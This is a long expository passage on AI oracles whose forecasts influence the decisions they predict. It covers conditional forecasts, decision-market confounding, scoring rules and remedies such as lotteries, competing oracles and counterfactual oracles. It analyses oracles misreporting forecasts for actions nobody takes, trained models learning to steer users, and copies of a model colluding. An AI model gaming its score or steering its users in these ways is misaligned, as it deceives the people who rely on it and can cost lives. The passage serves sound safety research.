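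As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show a language model learning to steer outcomes through its forecasts. This is only weak evidence that they won't, since their training has mostly given them no outcomes to steer. A simple test would be to train a model on simulated banks whose depositors read its forecasts, and see whether those forecasts settle at 90% or continue to 100%.

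## Asking for a forecast under each possible action

The mayor who left the flood barriers in the shed needed a conditional forecast, which gives a separate forecast for each action someone might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the UN climate panel's projections of global temperature under several levels of pollution.

Conditional forecasts also solve the stylised Covid problem, in which the policy makers' response makes any single forecast wrong. The forecaster reports two numbers, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policy makers choose the action with the lower number, and few infections follow. Both numbers are correct, and publishing them doesn't change how the virus would spread under either policy.

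Asking for a forecast under each action also helps in the intensive care unit where no single forecast could be right, because the doctors then see the predicted death rates with and without extra care. The user should still shrink these forecasts before comparing them, because choosing the action with the best forecast brings back the optimizer's curse.

### When the forecast no longer affects its target

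Boeken and colleagues call the target of a conditional forecast forecast-invariant if releasing the forecast doesn't change it. In symbols,

P(outcome | action, do(forecast)) = P(outcome | action),

where "do" means that someone sets the forecast to a given value from outside. This holds if

- the forecast affects the outcome only by affecting the action, and
- no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

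Their main theorem concerns a user who knows only which things can affect which, not how strongly. For this user, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if, once the action is known, no route remains by which the forecast could carry information about the outcome. If a route remains, some pattern of reactions consistent with the user's knowledge would make every forecast wrong, though the actual reactions may still allow a correct one.

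Forecast-invariance also leaves only one correct answer, so nobody has to choose between a 10% forecast and a 90% one. Retraining becomes simpler too. If the lender whose forecasts crept up to 8% had forecast the default rate at each interest rate instead, the first large batch of data would have given the right figures, at least for the rates it had actually charged. (An oracle may still gain by misreporting the forecast for an action nobody then takes, which is a problem for the scoring.)

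### Readers who react to the numbers

People other than the policy makers may also read the forecast. Suppose the policy makers give no order, but a public forecast of many infections frightens people into staying at home, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers the true chance by half a point. The forecast for "no distancing order" then has the reaction function *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*/2, and the only correct figure is 67%, not 100%. The user must again look for fixed points, now separately for each action, and there may be none if people react abruptly.

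This problem is worst for the newspaper's bank forecast, because thousands of depositors make the decision. Asking about the chance of a run "if the central bank guarantees deposits" accounts for the central bank's reaction but not the depositors'. The simplest defence is to show the forecasts only to whoever will take the action.

### Actions described too coarsely

"Distancing" could mean closing the schools or putting up posters. Suppose strict distancing leaves a 5% chance of many infections and lax distancing a 45% chance. Officials choose the lax version if the forecast "with distancing" is 25% or less, and the strict version if it is higher. Again no forecast is right, because any forecast of 25% or less leads to a 45% chance and any higher forecast leads to a 5% chance.

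The solution is to ask separately about each version of the action that the forecast might lead people to choose. This can require many questions, but asking an AI oracle takes little effort.

The action should also be something the user can do directly. A firm that asks what will happen "if we win the contract" will get a forecast for a world in which it won, perhaps because its rivals were in trouble. It should ask what will happen if it bids.

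### A forecast given an action is not a forecast of its effect

Hidden common causes do the most damage, because the forecasts can match every past record and still favour the wrong action.

In a hypothetical example, 200 banks are each deciding whether to pay a special dividend or keep the cash. Half are sound and half are shaky. Their managers know which, but the oracle doesn't have this information. Paying makes any bank less likely to survive the year, so most managers of shaky banks keep the cash, but most managers of sound banks pay anyway.

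| | Pay the dividend | Keep the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Sound banks | 72 of 80 survive (90%) | 19 of 20 survive (95%) |
| Shaky banks | 8 of 20 survive (40%) | 48 of 80 survive (60%) |
| All banks, as managers choose | 80 of 100 survive (80%) | 67 of 100 survive (67%) |
| If every bank did the same | 65% survive | 77.5% survive |

An accurate conditional forecast gives the percentages in the third row, which favour paying. Someone deciding what banks should do needs those in the fourth row, which favour keeping the cash. The two rows weight the sound and shaky banks differently:

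P(survive | pay) = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

P(survive | do(pay)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The first calculation uses the share of sound banks among those that chose to pay, and the second uses their share among all banks.

If a regulator sees a forecast of 80% survival for banks that pay a dividend and 67% for banks that don't, and orders every bank to pay, the overall survival rate falls from 73.5% to 65%. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. A dividend was a decent sign of a healthy bank while managers chose freely whether to pay, but it stops being one when every bank has to. More data of the same kind would have confirmed the 80% without showing the regulator that survival would fall.

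The example also shows why forecast-invariance requires that there be no hidden common cause. Suppose the regulator gives no order but publishes the two forecasts, and 40 of the shaky banks that would have kept their cash pay a dividend instead. Of the 140 banks that now pay, 96 survive, or 69%. The published 80% is wrong because publication changed which banks pay a dividend, even though a dividend's effect on each bank stayed the same.

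The oracle can avoid this problem if it can find out which banks are sound. It can forecast survival for each kind of bank under each action, then weight the results by each kind's share of all banks, which gives 65% and 77.5% for the two actions. People at the Forecasting Research Institute described a larger version of this method to Alexander. Ten yes-or-no background variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would be unreasonable to ask people to forecast but would take an AI system only some computing time. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

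The method corrects only for variables that somebody thought to include. It can also give a wrong answer if the action changes one of those variables. For instance, comparing banks with equal cash at the end of the year would hide much of the harm that the dividend did.

### The dispute over decision markets

People have argued about this problem for years in connection with betting markets. In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome, and all bets are refunded unless a named action happens. In a 1999 article, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise on decisions. He later called the idea futarchy when applied to government, where voters decide what they want and markets are used to pick the policies most likely to deliver it. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compared the chance of war if American troops move with the chance if they don't, and already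 listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the LessWrong user Anders_H, describes an imagined case in which a hidden common cause leads a futarchy to the wrong decision. In a 2022 blog post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in medicine. Dynomight's June 2025 post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on nuclear war that pays out only if the American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The declaration itself might raise the risk of war, but it would also suggest that the president was inclined to take other risks, so the price would combine the declaration's effect with what it revealed about the president.

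Letting the prices decide removes the influence of the president's mood, but the prices can still favor the worse option, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Whichever coin has the higher price when the markets close gets flipped, holders of its contracts receive $1 if it lands heads, and the other market is cancelled. Coin A is the better choice, but traders expect to learn more about coin B before the close. A trader who buys B for 90 cents makes 10 cents if it turns out to be the heads coin. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the market is cancelled and the trader gets the 90 cents back. Buying B at any price below $1 is therefore a good bet.

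Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, ran this market. The truth about coin B was due to come out a day before the market closed. Coin B rose to about 90%.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, concedes the result but considers the set-up highly contrived. In real decisions, nobody knows the exact odds, and there is no set date on which the truth will come out. The newsletter also describes a rock-paper-scissors match that Manifold's traders won 4–3 by using conditional markets to pick their moves. It hardly counts this as a test, and guessing would win such a match half the time.

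In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both this market and a harder variant give badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, and advises against it: traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides. In the Manifold case the last step was harmless, because everyone knew which kind of coin B was by the time the market closed.

The harder variant removes that comfort. Each day there is an equal small chance that the market closes at once or that the truth about coin B comes out. Before either happens, a contract on B is worth

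*x* = 0.59 + ½ × 0.41*x*,

where the last term is the refund a trader gets if the truth comes out first and is bad. This gives a price of 74 cents, against 60 for coin A. A much worse trick coin would win as well. With only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, B would trade at 62 cents, and if the market closed before the truth came out, the rule would pick a 45% chance of heads over a 60% one. Hanson's solution is to hold a new market just before each moment when a decision could be made, with "wait" as a third option.

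Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't fix the problem as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders can agree about everything that might happen if the market goes ahead but disagree about how the coin would land in cases where it is cancelled. They expect the same profit from any contract, so they will pay the same price, even though they disagree about the coin's overall chance of heads.

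Opinions differ widely on how much this matters. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, this problem alone is enough to cripple futarchy. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives his own example of a market whose prices favor keeping a chief executive the company should dismiss, but he says he designed it as a worst case and that such reversals are rare. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision-makers use information that the prices don't reflect. He therefore wants insiders to trade and the decision to be made within a short period announced in advance.

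Hanson's condition seems logically right, but few users will satisfy it. A board that meets a few days after reading a forecast will use information the oracle didn't have, as it should. The forecast for "if we close the factory" then includes the oracle's guess at why the board would close it. Even a board that follows the forecasts blindly has a problem if the oracle learned from the records of earlier boards that acted for private reasons, as the managers of the 200 banks did.

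### Letting chance decide some cases

If a coin toss decides whether a bank pays its dividend, the choice doesn't depend on anyone's private reasons. Sound and shaky banks are equally likely to pay, so the survival rate among banks that take each action is the rate we would expect if all the banks took it.

Hanson has suggested that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, since dropping a planned change usually does less harm than imposing an unwanted one. A reader pointed out that the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the bank example shows why. Randomly stopping 5 of the 100 banks that want to pay adds 5 banks to the 100 already keeping their cash, which hardly changes that group's overall survival rate. But the stopped banks alone have an expected survival rate of 88%, against 80% for the similar banks that went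 ahead, and this comparison shows the harm of paying. To distinguish an eight-point gap from chance (by two standard errors), a regulator would need about 70 random refusals, and so about 1,400 banks that wanted to pay.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* goes further by proposing to choose an action at random 0.1% of the time and cancel all the bets otherwise. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is evidence of.) The user is then free to act on the prices in the other 99.9% of cases. Traders won't do much research for a market that is nearly always cancelled, so the post suggests offering a thousand times the usual subsidy, perhaps through an insurer. A $10,000 subsidy becomes a 0.1% chance of paying out $10 million. Commenters objected that this would tie up traders' money and make their returns far more variable. The method also works only for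 the user's own decisions. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

An AI oracle needs no subsidy and has no money to tie up, so most of these costs disappear. A user can word the question as "if a lottery made us close the factory" rather than "if we close the factory". Occasionally holding the lottery is still the most direct way to check whether the answers are good, but it means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in the forecasts. The user can give terrible options a very low chance, or leave them out, as long as the forecasts don't set the odds.

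### Can AI forecasters answer these questions?

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute from about late 2025, which is known mainly from Alexander's account. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought AI systems were worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

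Causal forecasts are hard to check because researchers can observe only what happens after the action that was actually taken. The institute's answer is Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and continue playing. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, proposed something similar for human forecasters in 2017.

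Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) reported a first trial in *ForecastBench-Sim* in June. They switched one civilisation's government to a republic, or gave it 500 extra gold, and asked models to forecast the altered game. All nine models forecast it better on average when told of the change. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and a much worse 0.360 when told about the republic. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The paper calls these trials demonstrations, so neither result should carry much weight.

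In November, a larger study by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused eight Freeciv games and played each one forward 1,000 times to get nearly exact probabilities to compare forecasts with. The study asked 24 models for forecasts, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

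The revised forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119, or a typical miss of about 34 percentage points. Someone who knew the true probabilities before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would typically have missed by only 12 points. So most of the error came from not understanding the game rather than from failing to adjust for the fact.

The models did better with a simulated epidemic, in which a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Their error averaged about a quarter of the baseline's, and the more capable models tended to do best. However, only seven of the 24 models beat textbook epidemic equations at forecasting the outbreak without a vaccine. Where possible, the researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results probably understate what the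 models can do.

Nobody in the simulated epidemic decided to vaccinate because of something they privately knew, so the conditional and causal forecasts were the same. In the Freeciv study, the models only had to update on a fact, not work out cause and effect. Neither test shows whether a model given the records of the 200 banks would answer 80% or 65% when a regulator asks what will happen if every bank pays.

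## Rewarding honest forecasts about actions not taken

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle for two forecasts of bank survival, one if every bank pays a dividend and one if none does. Once the regulator decides, only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. This gives the oracle a new way to improve its score. It can make one option look bad enough that the regulator chooses the other, whose outcome is easier to predict.

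The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem in 2010 with an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* repeats. A user takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The oracle knows that the first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The user scores the oracle's forecasts with the logarithmic rule, under which a score closer to zero is better.

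- If the oracle reports 50% and 25%, the user takes the first action, and the expected score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- If it reports 20% and 25%, the user takes the second action, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The false 20% forecast improves the oracle's score but halves the user's chance of success. The oracle's record will still look excellent, because the second action succeeds a quarter of the time, as predicted.

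### The intensive care unit, with one forecast and with two

In the intensive care unit described earlier, 90% of one group of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it. The doctors give extra care only if the forecast risk of death is above 70%. The best-scoring single forecast is therefore exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care.

Asking for a forecast under each action solves this only if the oracle is honest. The table gives the expected Brier loss of each report.

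| Report | Extra care? | Deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| One forecast, just above 70% | Yes | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Yes | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.09 |

An honest oracle has a loss of 0.16, and an oracle that claims extra care is deadly reduces its loss to 0.09, because deaths are harder to predict among patients with a 20% risk than among those with a 90% risk. The false claim also leads to 70 more deaths per hundred patients. Any forecast above 90% for extra care would produce the same loss, since the doctors never provide the care and so never test the claim.

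Ordinary supervised training doesn't search for lies like this one, but it may not correct the same error when it arises by accident. If an oracle mistakenly puts the death rate with extra care at 95%, the doctors withhold the care, so no data on it arrive and the mistake can last indefinitely.

### Othman and Sandholm's theorem

Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't help, as Othman and Sandholm proved under three conditions:

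- the user consults a single oracle;
- the user always takes the action with the best forecast;
- the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike, so that relabelling them would not change any score.

Under these conditions, any scoring rule that strictly rewards honest forecasts about the action taken also leaves the oracle with a reason to misreport its forecasts about the other actions.

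When there are two outcomes and the scoring rule is symmetric and strictly proper, an honest forecast has its lowest expected score at 50%. An honest forecast for an action with a 25% chance of success therefore scores higher, on average, than one for an action with a 50% chance. The oracle can always get the user to take the 25% action by understating the other action's chance of success, and doing so doesn't lower its score.

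An asymmetric rule could reward the oracle for success as well as for accuracy, but its designers would then have to specify which outcomes are good and how good they are. This is simple when the goal is for a patient to live, but very hard for most policies.

In both examples, the forecast for the action taken was correct. Boeken and colleagues show that even this forecast can be wrong if the user chooses differently. Suppose the user in the first example takes the second action only if its forecast is at least 40% and the first action's forecast is at most 40%. If the oracle is honest, the user takes the first action, and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the oracle reports 40% for both, the user takes the second action, and the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.21. The oracle does better by overstating the chosen action's chance of success by 15 points. Boeken and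 colleagues prove that, without some knowledge of how the user decides, no ordinary proper scoring rule guarantees a correct forecast even for the action taken. This holds even when the conditional forecasts don't affect the outcome each action would have.

The user can sometimes get around the theorem by choosing at random, rewarding good outcomes, comparing a forecast with several outcomes at once, or consulting more than one oracle. Each approach drops an assumption the theorem relies on.

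### Choosing at random now and then

Chen, Kash and colleagues propose in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the user give every action some chance of being chosen, then divide the oracle's score by the chance of the action taken. Forecasts about unlikely actions are rarely scored, but their scores count for more when they are.

Suppose the doctors follow the forecasts 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time. The expected loss for the honest report is then

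0.95 × (0.16 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

The probabilities cancel, so the oracle faces the same incentives as if the doctors tried both actions on every patient. If it forecasts a 95% death rate with extra care, its loss for that action is (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16 = 0.72, and its total loss rises to 0.81.

The division is essential. With the same 5% lottery but ordinary scores, honesty would cost 0.157 and the lie only 0.122.

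Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. If two oracles' beliefs differ only about an action that the user will certainly not take, any given report has the same expected score for both. The scheme therefore cannot make honest reporting strictly best for both oracles.

Meeting this requirement with a 5% lottery leaves 50 in every 1,000 patients without extra care, and 35 more of them die than would have died with it. Making the lottery rarer saves lives but inflates the scores. An action with a 0.1% chance has its score multiplied by 1,000, and the worst possible payment grows without limit as the chance shrinks. To find the lowest chance a fixed budget allows for an action, the user can divide the largest payment the action might require, before any multiplication, by the budget.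 If that payment is £10 and the budget is £1,000, the action needs a chance of at least 1%.

The threat to choose badly must also be believable. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two software developers, and they concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". In a later paper, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show that, for a broad class of preferences, a user who only wants to know the best action can ask one expert for a recommendation and always follow it.

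Randomising works best for low-stakes, reversible and frequent choices, such as which of two reminder letters to send. Unlike the other remedies, it produces data on every action, so it corrects honest mistakes as well as lies. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated learning agents that each held part of the relevant information. Scores of this kind allowed the agents to learn a repeated decision problem in which the best action depends on the circumstances.

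### Paying the oracle by results

A user can also give the oracle a share in the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as selling the oracle shares in the user's project, where each share pays in proportion to the user's utility (a number for how good the outcome was). The price starts low and rises with each share. The oracle buys until the next share costs more than it expects that share to pay, so the user can infer from the number of shares bought how well the oracle expects the project to go.

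In the simplest version, the oracle reports an expected utility *m* for the action it recommends. If the outcome has utility *y*, its score is *my* − *m*²/2. When the true expected utility is *u*, the expected score is

*mu* − *m*²/2 = *u*²/2 − (*m* − *u*)²/2.

The second term is smallest when *m* = *u*, so the oracle scores highest when it reports honestly. The first term grows with *u* (as long as utilities aren't negative), so the oracle also scores highest when it recommends the best action. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, recommending extra care has an expected score of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, compared with 0.1²/2 = 0.005 for recommending against it.

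Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can strictly reward an expert for revealing the best action and its expected utility, but nothing else about that action's outcome. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action leads to one outcome for certain. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, forecasting the outcome would score 1 for the bad action and only 0.1 for the best one. Adding that score to the payment gives the expert an incentive to recommend the more predictable action.

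Boeken and colleagues found a way to add it safely if the user knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. They score the oracle by

utility + Δ × accuracy,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy bonus can never exceed Δ, so it is never worth recommending a worse action to earn it.

With only two outcomes, survival and death, Δ hardly matters. With the Brier score, any bonus up to the full size of the utility payment is safe, because a change in the chance of survival always changes the utility by at least as much as it changes the accuracy. With three outcomes, Δ can matter. Suppose a hospital cares only about survival, but the oracle also forecasts whether survivors will have a short or a long stay.

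| | Die | Short stay | Long stay | Utility | Accuracy | Total if Δ = 0.1 | Total if Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.98 | 0.740 | 1.054 | 0.987 |
| Treatment B | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.962 | 1.056 | 0.970 |

With a bonus of 0.1, the oracle scores better if the hospital uses treatment B, because that treatment makes the length of stay easy to predict, even though it kills twice as many patients. The bonus is certain to be safe only if it is smaller than the 0.02 gap in survival, but a hospital that already knew the gap would have less need for the oracle.

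A user with two oracles can avoid this problem by giving them separate tasks. The first recommends an action, and the user rewards it according to the result. The second then forecasts what will happen under the recommended action, and the user scores it with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second oracle has no influence over the choice of action, so it can't gain by trying to steer that choice.

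All of these schemes require the user to rate the outcome numerically. The user can do this after seeing what happens, without writing out their values in advance. But if the hospital rates only survival at 30 days, an oracle scores better by recommending whatever keeps patients alive until then, even if they die soon after. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the user's values or their ability to report them. For example, an oracle scored on a government's satisfaction with a policy would do well by recommending policies that suppress complaints. Scoring an oracle on outcomes gives it a reason to prefer some outcomes to others, which many people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

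### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues' other proposal, to score only an estimate of the forecast's error, extends to conditional forecasts. Suppose *n* similar cases received the same forecast *p* and the same action, and the outcome occurred in a fraction *r* of them. The estimated squared error is

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The last term corrects for chance variation. If the forecast was 20% and two of the ten patients who receive extra care die, the estimate is 0 − 0.16/9 = −0.018. The estimate can be negative in one batch, but it averages zero when the forecast is correct.

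In the intensive care unit, the honest report now has an expected loss of zero whichever action the doctors take, so the oracle can't gain by lying to make them withhold care. But the lie also has an expected loss of zero, because the doctors see only that 90% of patients die without extra care, as forecast. The oracle therefore has no incentive to be honest about the action not taken.

Combining this method with a lottery does reward honesty about every action. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, it doesn't require the user to know the exact chance of choosing each action. But it needs at least two comparable cases for each action, so it doesn't work for one-off decisions.

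### Setting two oracles against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a remedy in which the user asks two or more oracles for forecasts under every action. Once the outcome is known, each oracle's final score is its own proper score minus the average of the others' proper scores. The final scores always sum to zero, so one oracle can gain only what the others lose. This method requires neither a lottery nor a measure of how good outcomes are.

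With two oracles and the Brier score, the first oracle's expected score is

(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their forecasts for the action taken and *q* is the true probability. Each oracle's loss also contained *q*(1 − *q*), the unpredictability of the outcome, but this has cancelled. An action that is easy to predict is equally easy for both, so getting the user to take it is no advantage.

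The user also needs a rule for choosing an action when the oracles disagree. The paper's main proof uses an "optimistic" rule, under which the user considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If one oracle in the hospital forecasts that 95% of patients will die with extra care and the other forecasts 20%, the doctors use the 20% forecast and provide the care. The first oracle then scores 0² − 0.75² = −0.56, and the second scores 0.56.

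The proof assumes that all oracles know the true probabilities. It considers an equilibrium, a set of reports in which no oracle could do better by changing only its own report. The steps for two oracles are as follows.

1. **Both oracles expect a score of zero.** If one expected less, it could copy the other's report. Their scores would then be equal whatever happened, so it would get zero.
2. **Neither makes any action look better than the best action really is.** Suppose one did. The user would then take an action that some oracle had overrated. The other oracle could give the true forecast for that action without changing the user's choice, because the optimistic rule ignores less favourable forecasts. It would beat the exaggerator and expect more than zero, which contradicts step 1.
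3. **Neither makes the best action look worse than it is.** Suppose one did. The other could forecast that action truthfully. By step 2 no other action looks better, so the user would take it, and the truthful oracle would again expect more than zero.

So in every equilibrium the user takes the best action, and both oracles forecast its outcome correctly. This gives the user more than rewarding results can, because it strictly rewards an honest forecast of everything that might follow from the chosen action, without requiring the user to score outcomes numerically. The user still has to be able to say which of two forecasts they prefer.

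*Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must score each oracle relative to the others in this way. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

### What the competition leaves unchecked

The guarantee covers the best action but constrains forecasts about the other actions much less. In the hospital, both oracles could forecast that 21% of patients die without extra care, when the truth is 90%. The doctors would still provide the care, because the forecast with it is 20%, so nobody would test the 21%. One oracle could expose the other's error only by forecasting less than 20% itself, so that the doctors withheld care, and that forecast would be even further from the truth. The doctors would make the right choice but think the extra care made little difference, and a manager might then cut it to save money.

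The logarithmic score prevents some extreme claims. If one oracle forecasts certain death without extra care, the other can forecast 19% and get the doctors to withhold care. The first oracle's loss becomes infinite as soon as one patient survives. Under the Brier score, the second oracle would lose by using this tactic.

*Joint Scoring Rules* considers a rule under which the user takes an action the oracles disagree about whenever there is one. This rewards honesty about every action, but it fails if the forecasts contain any noise, because the oracles then disagree slightly about everything and the user ends up choosing at random. A better solution is to add a small lottery among good options. Competition between the oracles keeps forecasts honest for every action in the lottery, and the user can leave out terrible actions, which Chen and colleagues' method for a single oracle does not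 allow.

When there are many actions, the user can split them into two halves, ask what will happen if they end up choosing from each half, keep the better half, and repeat until one action remains. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 actions, and the paper proves that this process preserves the oracles' incentives. This makes it easier to describe actions in the detail that conditional forecasts need.

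### Does it work in training?

*Joint Scoring Rules* tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and usually took the actions that looked best, but gave every action some chance of being chosen.

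The experimenters deliberately built in an incentive to steer. They trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score, and the training calculation included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. They compared three versions:

- ordinary scoring, with nothing to prevent steering;
- zero-sum scoring against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts;
- zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same model, which they produced by switching off random parts of the network.

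Under ordinary scoring, the models became the most accurate about the action the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by keeping the user away from it. Accuracy across all actions and the user's utility both kept rising under both versions of zero-sum scoring. The differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

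In a second experiment, the researchers tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as deleting the forecast's effect on the user's choice from the training calculation. This isn't surprising, because the scores of two identical forecasts differ by zero whichever action the user takes, so a model gains nothing by changing the user's choice. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed steering faster than either method and left the user better off, though only its lead over deletion was statistically significant.

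The results held up when the experimenters switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters, trained the models on historical data first, or let the user choose only among the better half of the actions.

So a developer who trains by gradient descent and can leave out the steering part may not need a second oracle. Competition between oracles is more useful when there is no separate part to leave out, as when developers train by trial and error or keep whichever model has the best live score. The experiments didn't cover those cases, and they didn't use language models or real decisions.

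### Oracles that know different things

Real oracles won't all know the true probabilities. An example from Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper shows that this matters even with many forecasters. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. A betting market puts the chance at 67% for solar and 40% for wind, and pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader knows that solar's real chance is 33% and agrees with the market about wind. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar bets and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader gets paid for the correction.

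The optimistic rule blocks this trick, since one oracle can't lower the company's estimate for wind while another still forecasts 40%. But if one oracle forecasts 67% for solar and a better-informed one forecasts 33%, the rule makes the company use the 67% and choose the worse investment. The better-informed oracle gains from its rival's mistake but can't prevent it.

Suppose instead that the rival puts solar at only 10%. If the informed oracle reports the true 33%, the company chooses wind, and both oracles score zero. If it claims 41%, the company chooses solar, and its expected score is (0.10 − 0.33)² − (0.41 − 0.33)², or about 0.05. Unequal knowledge therefore gives the informed oracle a reason to steer again, now towards whatever its rival understands least rather than whatever is easiest to predict.

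Taking the most favourable forecast also makes the optimizer's curse worse. In the earlier example with 100 plans, if the user takes the higher of two independent forecasts for each plan, the winning plan's forecast averages about 3.9, but the plan is worth only about 1.9. If the user averages the two forecasts instead, the winner's forecast averages 3.07 and the plan is worth 2.05. A user who takes the higher forecast would have to shrink it by about half to correct for this.

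### Users who won't follow the rule

The proof also requires the user to follow the optimistic rule, which may be hard for doctors who have just read that a treatment could be deadly. Suppose they cautiously judge each action by its least favourable forecast. If one oracle says that everyone who gets extra care will die, they withhold it, so the claim goes untested and both oracles score zero. The other oracle can at best force a tie between the two actions, by saying that everyone without extra care will die too.

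Averaging the oracles' forecasts is a more natural compromise. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that it works for two oracles if the user's preferences are reasonably consistent. With three or more, there can be an equilibrium in which they all understate how good the best action is, because no single oracle can raise the average enough for the user to take that action. The guarantee holds again if oracles can team up against a dishonest one, or if the user occasionally leaves a random oracle out of the average.

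Even when the user follows the rule, the theorem describes only equilibria. It is always an equilibrium for every oracle to be honest, but the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Copies of one model

*Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that unequal knowledge is less of a worry if both forecasts come from the same model. This is probably right, but using similar oracles weakens another part of the proof. Steps 2 and 3 depend on one oracle changing its report while the other's stays the same. Two copies of a model given the same question may well change their answers together. Their scores would then be equal whatever they reported, so scoring would give them no reason to report the truth.

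This does little harm in gradient training, because the calculation treats the rival's forecast as fixed and still moves each forecast for a chosen action towards the outcome. It matters more for a model that searches for its best report and can work out that its copy will do the same. Such a model would expect zero from every report, so any other preference, however slight, could determine its report.

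Separate oracles can also agree without losing any score, for example if both tell the hospital that 95% die with extra care. The competition works only because either could gain 0.56 by departing from the agreement, and two systems that valued a shared aim more than the score could forgo that gain. A developer can make this less likely by using models from different companies with different training data, but those models are also the most likely to have different information.

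## Scoring the oracle only on forecasts nobody saw

One way to discourage steering is to change the score, as competition between oracles does. Another is to keep an ordinary proper score but hide a few forecasts from everyone and score only those.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system scored this way a counterfactual oracle. The procedure has four steps.

1. The user asks about something a machine can check later, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this year.
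2. The oracle answers, and a random draw that it can't predict or influence decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding is small, perhaps 1%.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of zero, whatever it said, and its work on the question ends. Only then do people read the answer.

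The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is its answer, *F* is the quantity it was asked about, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the draw hid the answer and 0 if people read it.

### Why influencing readers earns nothing

Call the hiding rate *h*, and let *q*₀ be the chance of a bank run when nobody reads the forecast. With the Brier score, an oracle that forecasts *p* has an expected loss of

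*h* × [(*p* − *q*₀)² + *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)].

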